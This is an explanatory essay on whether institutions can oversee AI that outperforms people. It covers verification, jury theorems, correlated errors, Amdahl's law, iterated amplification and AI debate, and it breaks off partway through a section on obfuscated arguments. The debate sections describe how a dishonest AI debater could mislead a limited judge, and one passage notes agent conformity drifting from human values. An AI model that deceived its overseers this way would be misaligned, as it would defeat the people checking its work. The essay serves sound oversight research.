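# Can human institutions keep pace with highly capable AI? Collective judgement, oversight, governance and cooperation

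## The question, its terms and where AI stands in late 2026

An institution is an organised group of people with roles, rules and procedures, such as a firm, court, regulator, scientific journal or market. Institutions do much of the intellectual work that one person could not do alone, and they supervise that work through audits, appeals, inspections and peer review. AI systems now outperform individual people at a growing number of tasks, so researchers in AI safety and governance ask whether institutions can keep pace, especially those whose own members use AI. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system that does not yet exist and would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks.

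Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes to the company's software in April 2026 and cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and engineers mostly directed and reviewed. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic has an interest in making its product look capable, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found similar congestion in work records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry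 out long tasks with little supervision, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

An engineer who has to approve 800 such fixes faces two easily confused questions. The performance question is whether the team could have done the work as well as the AI did. The engineer estimates that it could not have, or that it would have needed four years. The oversight question, which is harder to answer, is whether the team can judge and steer a system that outperforms it. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but a fix that stops an error can also open a security hole, which the error count would not show.

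People can sometimes check AI work that they could not produce themselves. Mathematicians failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, but when an AI-written proof appeared in November 2026, they confirmed it within about a day. Conversely, a newspaper with ten good editors may write any single article as well as a chatbot does but be unable to check ten thousand chatbot articles. Work on overseeing AI goes by two names. Scalable oversight covers methods by which people, or weaker trusted systems, can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Scalable governance covers rules, agencies and checks whose power to see, judge and act grows with the capability and number of AI systems.

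### Four things to compare

Claims that "people" can or cannot keep up with AI often leave it unclear who the people are. A single person is limited by the length of a working day and by their own education. An unaided institution can divide labour among its members. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a hospital, which treats many more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff could. A group's ability to solve problems or make judgements, as distinct from its members' individual ability, is its collective intelligence. In an augmented institution, members use AI systems but people still make the binding decisions. The comparison is with a single AI system, but its boundaries are less clear than the term suggests, because operators can run many copies of a model at once and agents already hand work to other agents.

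An augmented institution differs from an AI system with nominal human oversight because its people check the AI's work before they approve it. A team that merges whatever Claude proposes because nobody has time to read it is an augmented institution in name only.

### Speed, numbers and quality

An AI system could surpass people in more than one way, and institutions are better placed to handle some of these than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work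 that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

Institutions resemble only the collective form of superintelligence. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs can be divided into tasks that individual people can handle. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, because people think and type too slowly. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. That claim is less certain, because it rests on a thought experiment and nobody knows what ten thousand well-organised physicists could achieve. Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any present human group, though some writers think humanity already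 qualifies and others deny that corporations come close.

In oversight, an institution can react quickly to situations it has planned for, but must otherwise stop and deliberate. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can step in at once, but no faster than any individual would, and the company's own intelligence contributes only through procedures and incentives that it worked out months or years before. AI tools can speed up drafting and searching inside an augmented institution, but binding decisions will take human time as long as people make them.

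Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so the forms differ in what they can do directly but perhaps not in what they can achieve in the end. This is limited comfort to an institution trying to keep pace with a fast AI system, because the system could have speed, numbers and quality all at once.

### Checking and doing

An institution that performs worse than an AI may still be able to oversee it, because checking an answer often takes less time and talent than finding it. Solving a sudoku, for example, involves trying many candidates, but checking a solution only requires reading each row, column and box once. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

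Formal proof is the most impressive case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which every step is explicit enough for a program to check. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, because a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel might contain a bug, so Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded one of them accepting the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80.

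People still had a small but critical job: confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass every checker. The statement takes up a couple of lines in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

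AI has also reduced the time needed to put arguments into checkable form. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would take 132,800 person-hours. The estimate applies an old rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page and assumes that research is twenty times harder. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and machine hours are not equivalent to person-hours, but even if both introduce considerable error, a wide gap would remain.

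Most work is harder to check. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for a population takes years. Long-range policies are even harder to evaluate. If an AI system drafts a pension reform meant to last fifty years, the results will arrive after most of the officials who approved it have retired, nobody can run the same country again without the reform, and citizens disagree about what a good result would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that more computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise drive up the cost of verifying it. It predicts that economic pressure will then lead firms to deploy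 unverified work rather than wait for it to be checked.

Effort in advance can improve some of this. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. An AI critic may also help, since people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase but much better at deciding whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. But a critic helps only with the bugs it finds. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code changes, it estimated that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website.

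The volume of work to be checked is a separate obstacle, even where each check is easy. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models this with a fixed human capacity for checking. Suppose machines can check 20% of an occupation's output and people must check the other 80%, but have time for only half of that. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If AI doubles the output and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have time for only a quarter of their part, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job. The model covers only capacity, so it doesn't show how many errors the unchecked part contains.

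### Augmentation and complementarity

Whether an augmented institution performs well depends on what one compares it with. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Complementarity, which some studies call synergy, means that people with AI do better than the better of the two alone. In the notation of *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), where L is the average error on a task, complementarity requires

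L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) ).

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, and an AI system gets 85 right on the same scans. If the doctor gets 80 right when shown the system's answers, that is augmentation, because the doctor gets ten more right than alone, but it is not complementarity, because the AI alone would have got five more right than the two together.

It is easy to see how the five went missing. Suppose the doctor overruled the system on some scans, corrected 5 of its 15 mistakes, and spoiled 10 of its 85 correct answers: 85 + 5 − 10 = 80. Had the doctor corrected 8 and spoiled 4, the pair would have reached 89 and beaten both partners. So when people act by overruling a stronger system, complementarity depends on whether they can tell its mistakes from its correct answers, which is the oversight question again at the scale of one consulting room. (A team can also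 combine two opinions into an answer that neither partner proposed, so overruling is not the only route.)

The distinction matters in practice because experiments often test only for augmentation, which is easier to measure. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons of people using generative AI with people working alone. Only 171 also tested the AI by itself. On average, the researchers found augmentation without complementarity, as they had for mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Where that pattern holds, an institution that cares only about its average score should let the AI work alone, and the case for keeping people in charge has to rest on something else, such as accountability or protection against rare but serious failures.

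### AI in December 2026, and the evidence about it

AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day or more. Their progress is usually measured by the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. According to Anthropic, the figure for its best model rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In November, METR's researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty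 and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. AI has proved famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. It also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval (*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, EconoTimes, 2026), and OpenAI's president gave a share close to Anthropic's (*RSI Is the New AGI*). AI's judgement has improved less than these abilities. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest public ones, met the standard that the research group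 Epoch AI sets for its employees. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Wei attributes this unevenness to developers being able to train AI most easily on tasks whose results they can check, which would mean that AI advances fastest where oversight is easiest.

Since nobody has a superintelligence to test, all the evidence comes from weaker systems or from reasoning, and each kind has limits. A theorem about voting or judges holds wherever its assumptions do, but it does not show whether a real committee meets them. Contests produce a clear winner, but mostly in games and other tasks where winning is easy to define. Controlled experiments can isolate what an AI adviser changes, but many use short tasks with known answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled estimates do not establish effects on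 learning, skill retention or the performance of organisations. Observation of working institutions, such as Chen and Stratton's study of software firms, captures real deadlines and tired reviewers but leaves more doubt about causes. A case report can prove that something happened once, but not how often it would happen again. Models of cooperation between states or AI agents show what follows from assumed incentives, which the actual parties may not have. Expert argument can address systems far beyond today's, but nobody can yet check it against what happens.

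## Theory: what a group can do that its members cannot

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785, is still the standard argument that groups judge better than individuals. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, a larger panel is more likely to reach the right verdict than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

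Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and the panel decides by majority vote. Three judges reach the right verdict if all of them are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 0.648, or about 65%. Eleven judges get to 75%, and 101 judges to 98%. Larger panels do better without any judge becoming more accurate, because different judges make mistakes in different cases and those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

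By the same arithmetic, a group becomes less accurate as it grows if its members are wrong more often than right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, three of them reach the right verdict 35% of the time, and 101 of them only 2%. People who are usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of question, such as cases that depend on a convincing forgery. On those questions, a larger panel is less likely to be right than one judge picked at random.

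Condorcet also assumed that all voters have equal ability, which is a poor fit for a panel that includes a strong AI system. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is right 79% of the time, so adding the two people makes the verdict less reliable. It would take a majority vote of about forty independent people of that ability to match the AI alone.

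Weighting the votes by reliability fixes this problem but gives the people little influence. If both answers start out equally likely, the AI's vote multiplies the odds on its answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each person's vote multiplies the odds on theirs by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Six people must all disagree with the AI before the odds favour their answer, because 1.5⁵ is 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is 11.4. If the AI is right 99% of the time, twelve people must disagree. Setting the weights is itself a task of oversight, because somebody has to know how reliable the AI is on this kind of question.

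### Shared mistakes

Real judges are rarely independent. They hear the same witnesses, learn from the same textbooks and sit in the same hot room. A secret ballot keeps them from copying one another, but it doesn't help if they all believed the same false testimony. When members of a group tend to make mistakes on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and voting cannot cancel them.

A short calculation shows how much they cost. Let n judges each estimate some quantity, let each estimate have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of their average is then

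(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For independent judges it would be s² divided by their number. So n correlated judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. However many more join, the figure never passes 1/r, which is five. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small survey would hardly detect, caps a crowd of millions at a hundred.

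The formula is exact for averages of estimates. For majority votes it is only a rough guide, because it also matters how the errors bunch together. Imagine judges who are right 60% of the time overall, but in an uneven way. In 80% of cases the evidence is sound and each judge is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading and each is right only 20% of the time. Here is how often a majority of them would be right, next to the two simpler cases:

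| Judges | Each right 60%, independently | Each right 60%, but sometimes misled together | Each right 40%, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 2% |

A huge panel of these judges gets every sound case right and every misleading case wrong, so its accuracy stalls at 80%. This is troubling because the problem is hard to see in small panels. Someone who tested panels of three and eleven would see almost no difference from Condorcet's ideal and might well conclude that a panel of a hundred was worth paying for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general theorem of this type, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, in which a very large group does about as well as the facts available to it allow. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the idea of infallible crowds as untenable, but still defend the weaker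 idea that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

One classical model of dependence has an "opinion leader" whose view every other voter copies with some probability. A chatbot that everybody in an office consults could easily become that leader, leaving the office with fewer independent opinions than employees. Researchers have measured how far the errors of people and models coincide. Shared errors also limit juries of people who judge debates between AI systems, as well as groups of AI systems. A thousand copies of one model that share their blind spots add little by voting, and agents that influence one another can do even worse. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses phase diagrams from statistical physics to predict when conformity will turn a whole population of agents away from human values.

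### Diversity against ability

If shared mistakes are the problem, it makes sense to look for members who think differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), reporting that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individual performers. People usually summarise this result as "diversity trumps ability".

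In the Hong-Page model, a solver takes a proposed answer and either improves it or leaves it alone, and a team passes the answer round until nobody can improve it further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver can turn a into b and c into d, but gets stuck at b. Another can only turn b into c. The first solver is better on its own, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points against 0.69 for the second. But two copies of the first solver, starting from a, still get stuck at b, while the two different solvers together can go from a to b to c to d.

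Hong and Page also ran a simulation, and Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They gave each of 2,000 points on a ring a random height between 1 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, each from 1 to 12, and moves ahead by one of them whenever that takes it higher. Teams of nine randomly picked solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and the random team did better in 97.6% of the runs. The nine best tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

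The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem accompanying the simulation is false as stated, because it needs a further condition that no two answers have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its proof also depends on unlimited clones of each solver, which she illustrated with a die whose every throw picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Keeping the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws almost certainly produces fifty copies of the single best one. It is unsurprising that the first team beats the second, and organisations do not hire staff this way.

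Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the value of randomness, a familiar technique in computer science. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. This part of her criticism has held up less well. The measure compares step lengths position by position, so it gives the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) the highest possible diversity score even though they use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, without using randomness, that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and those teams clearly beat the random ones. Singer also attributes the result to diversity rather than randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2018). Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), dismisses most of Thompson's objections but finds considerable value in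 her discussion of randomisation.

More seriously, no solver in the original simulation is really an expert. The heights are random, so a solver that excels on one ring is no more likely than any other to excel on the next. Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring points had similar heights and skill carried over from one problem to another. Past a certain smoothness, the team of top performers won, though narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). When they then allowed a wider range of step lengths, the diverse team won again. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

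The model leaves out the hardest parts of a comparison with highly capable AI. All solvers agree on which answers are better, and they check answers without effort or error. The model also assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone, which rules out a superintelligence. Thompson points out that a program that checked all 2,000 points would beat any team that did not always find the highest one. Diversity helps when every solver gets stuck somewhere, but a sufficiently able system might not get stuck.

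### Diversity as a case for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the most ambitious use of these results, in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012). She argues that including more people brings in more ways of seeing a problem, so an inclusive body should, other things being equal, decide better than a select one. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. One juror's doubts start a discussion that moves the jury from a mistaken guilty verdict to an acquittal, and no juror, including the doubter, could have made the case for acquittal alone.

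Romaniega objects that politics does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Citizens disagree about what would count as a good outcome, whereas the theorem's solvers all rank the answers identically. The random group in the theorem also always ends up unanimous and correct, which we would not expect of a parliament.

Landemore relies on another of Page's results for the voting that follows discussion. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates, which is the average squared distance of those estimates from the group's average. Suppose the true figure is 14 and two people guess 10 and 20. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. The diversity of their guesses is 25, so their average guess of 15 has a squared error of 26 − 25 = 1.

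More diversity does not always make a group more accurate. If the second person guesses 30 instead, the diversity rises from 25 to 100, but the average squared error rises from 26 to 136 and the group's squared error from 1 to 36. Different opinions help when they err in opposite directions, but a wilder guess mostly adds error. Landemore concedes that if citizens share prejudices, majority rule will amplify them. She thinks the worst case is unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent, but this is a claim about societies, and the mathematics cannot support or refute it.

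She has since given experts a larger role. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reviewed two decades of these models and found that they generally favour inclusive decision-making but also support bringing experts back in some contexts. The debate continues, with Barrett (2025) arguing in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

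### Group intelligence in the laboratory

Psychologists have asked more directly whether groups have an intelligence of their own. Individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. According to AI Impacts, the groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and their success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest individual intelligence.

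That finding would be encouraging for institutions, because coordination is easier to improve than the intelligence of staff. But some later studies attributed most of the difference between groups to the members' own IQ, while Woolley and others found the common factor again when they pooled more data. The factor may well be real but depend more on members' ability than the first study suggested.

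Older experiments, which AI Impacts also summarises, show where groups do better than individuals. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw watched groups of four work on logic problems. On the hardest problems, most of the suggestions they rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had objected. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at composing them, which fits the idea that groups do better partly because they catch errors.

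Adding members to a group does not always improve its performance. Taylor and Faust (1952) had individuals, pairs and groups of four play "twenty questions", in which players identify an unknown object by asking yes-or-no questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Larger groups did better when people estimated weights and an experimenter averaged their answers. The results differ because an average uses everybody's guess, while players in a twenty-questions group have to share one line of questioning. *The more the merrier?* (2018) likewise found that large groups might be a poor choice for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. Many of the decisions governments face are of this kind.

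### The limit set by serial work

However good its judgement, an institution also needs time. Some steps have to wait for others, and if people must take some of those steps, AI can speed up only the rest. Let h be the share of the original time that goes to steps people must take at human speed, and let AI do everything else k times faster. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

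Suppose a regulator takes 100 days to assess a new drug, and hearings and deliberation take ten of them, so h = 0.1. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the assessment takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the assessment takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even with infinitely fast AI it would take ten days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that cannot run entirely in parallel.

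When the whole process takes 10.9 days, the human steps make up 92% of the elapsed time, up from 10%. This would explain why code review becomes a noticeable bottleneck in firms that adopt AI agents, even when reviewers work as fast as before.

The limit applies to a single job from start to finish. A regulator with enough staff can assess many drugs at once, and it can also reduce the human share of each job. Cutting the hearings from ten days to one would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. But if the hearings are where people catch the AI's mistakes, cutting them would weaken oversight. Institutions also take time to change their procedures. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, as saying that today's political, economic and legal institutions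 "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

### Society as a superintelligence

Some writers think it is a mistake to see institutions and AI as being in a contest. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can all do things that individuals cannot do alone. He thinks AI extends these social relationships, and that engineers who treat it as a separate mind make it more dangerous and less useful.

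One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. No worker can learn everything about making a car, so managers choose which facts about the wider process each worker most needs. Workers can then improve their own step. He also stresses common knowledge, meaning things that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. People may privately agree that a government is corrupt and still do nothing, because each thinks the others disagree.

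This partly conflicts with Condorcet, since information that everybody shares tends to make their errors more alike. A group needs common knowledge to act together, but to find the truth it also needs people who reached their views separately. Community Notes, which Weyl discussed in a lecture at the Columbia Data Science Institute in December 2025, provides some of both. It attaches a correction to a social media post only if people with different perspectives rate the correction as helpful. The correlation formula gives a reason to favour this rule, because ten approvals from people who usually disagree carry more information than ten from people who always vote alike.

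Weyl's broader claim depends on a loose definition of superintelligence. A corporation can do things that no employee can, but the stricter definition requires much more. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts article suggests a good test. When a top chess program makes a move that looks foolish, a sensible player assumes that the move is good. People don't make the same assumption about corporations, whose share prices often rise when they drop a policy that outsiders had recognised as a mistake for years.

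Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the social view to AI itself. They expect a "combinatorial society" of people and AI agents working in shifting combinations, rather than one giant mind improving itself. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, yet the system worked. They also cite their own finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce something like an argument between several speakers, and that encouraging this conversation makes the answers more accurate.

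That finding supports their view that reasoning is social, but it is not obviously good news for human institutions. If a single model can carry out the argument internally, it can get some of the benefits of a group without any people. The theorems don't require people either. Hong and Page's solvers need to get stuck in different places, and a team made up only of different AI systems could meet that condition. To justify including people on performance alone, they would have to catch mistakes that the AI systems miss.

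Evans and colleagues also propose a form of oversight called institutional alignment. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury have clear rules, whoever fills them, and the proposal would give AI agents similar roles. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might examine an executive agency's risk assessments. Otherwise, they think, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to police AI-assisted traders. The idea is reasonable, but the correlation problem applies to it in full. If the auditor and the company use versions of the same model, the auditor may overlook the faults it is there to find.

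They insist that people will stay in the loop, but their essay offers no proof or experiment to show that people could do the job. They also expect there to be trillions of agents, and even one trillion would be about 125 for every person alive.

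## Theory: how a weaker judge could oversee a stronger system

People could never read everything that trillions of AI agents produced, and they would not understand some of it. Most proposals for scalable oversight therefore use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and try to leave people with questions they can answer in minutes.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, trains AI models through delegation, much as a minister deciding whether to build a railway asks one team about costs and another about demand, then combines their reports. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe it as automating and amplifying a baseline of human judgement, and list it alongside factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each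 take a manageable amount of time.

Suppose a city engineer has ten minutes to decide whether to replace an old bridge, and an AI model can already answer questions about as well as she could in ten minutes. In the first round, she splits her question into four: how long the bridge will last, what repairs would cost, what a new bridge would cost, and how many people would use it. Four copies of the model answer, and she combines their answers into a recommendation. She spends only ten minutes, but the recommendation draws on the equivalent of about 50 minutes of her thought. Developers then train the model on many such questions and combined answers until it can give answers of that quality directly.

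In the second round, the engineer asks the same four questions, but each copy now answers as well as a person with four helpers. For example, the copy that estimates repair costs does about as well as if it had asked separately about the deck, foundations, steel and labour. Her recommendation now rests on 10 + 4 × 50 = 210 minutes of thought, and developers then train the model on these better answers. After ten rounds, the total would exceed 230,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work, though the engineer would still spend ten minutes on each question.

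This arithmetic holds only if nothing goes wrong in training. The second-round recommendation depends on 21 answers: the engineer's own, four from the model, and the 16 smaller ones that the model has learned to do without. If each is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the recommendation is right only 81% of the time. Ten rounds would involve more than a million answers, so the method can work only if people split questions in ways that expose mistakes, for example by estimating the repair cost in two independent ways. People must also know how to split the question in the first place, and nobody knows, for example, which subquestions would have led ten thousand average physicists to general relativity.

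### Debate

In a debate, the judge needs the answer to only one of a question's many subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and developers train both systems to win.

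"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut that, Bob wins, and the judge has learned the deciding fact without hearing about beaches or the weather in February. Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii at this point, because a debater who changes its answer concedes the debate.

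The full case for Bali is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is still good evidence about the whole tree, because either debater would have taken a better path if there were one. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate any single move in a game of Go can see who won and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

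Debate could help with code review, which has become a bottleneck in software firms. Suppose one AI system writes a large change and a second system, the reviewer, claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a shared library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version quickly, without reading the rest of the change.

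All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It fails if the debaters can invent their evidence. For example, a debate can't help a judge decide whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Kovařík and Carey suggest rating debate designs by the accuracy of their most persuasive answer, because a system trained to win will learn to give that answer.

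### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how far debate could widen the range of problems a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a limited computer program, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can settle only problems that are easy to solve. If one AI system offers it an answer, it can also settle problems whose answers are easy to check, such as a sudoku. A second system that looks for flaws in the answer widens the range further, as does each further turn in the debate.

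If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, some of them might take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Examples include playing perfectly in a game of Go with a limited number of moves and simulating a physical process over an astronomical number of steps.

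Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge asks her how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. The correct figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings only one number is left, so the judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime. Counting all the primes of up to 300 digits one by one would be infeasible, but a debate about them would take only about a thousand halvings.

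The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. If the result held in practice, oversight would be limited by the AI systems' ability and the quality of their training rather than by the judge's ability.

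### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters do not have unlimited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not find its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor.

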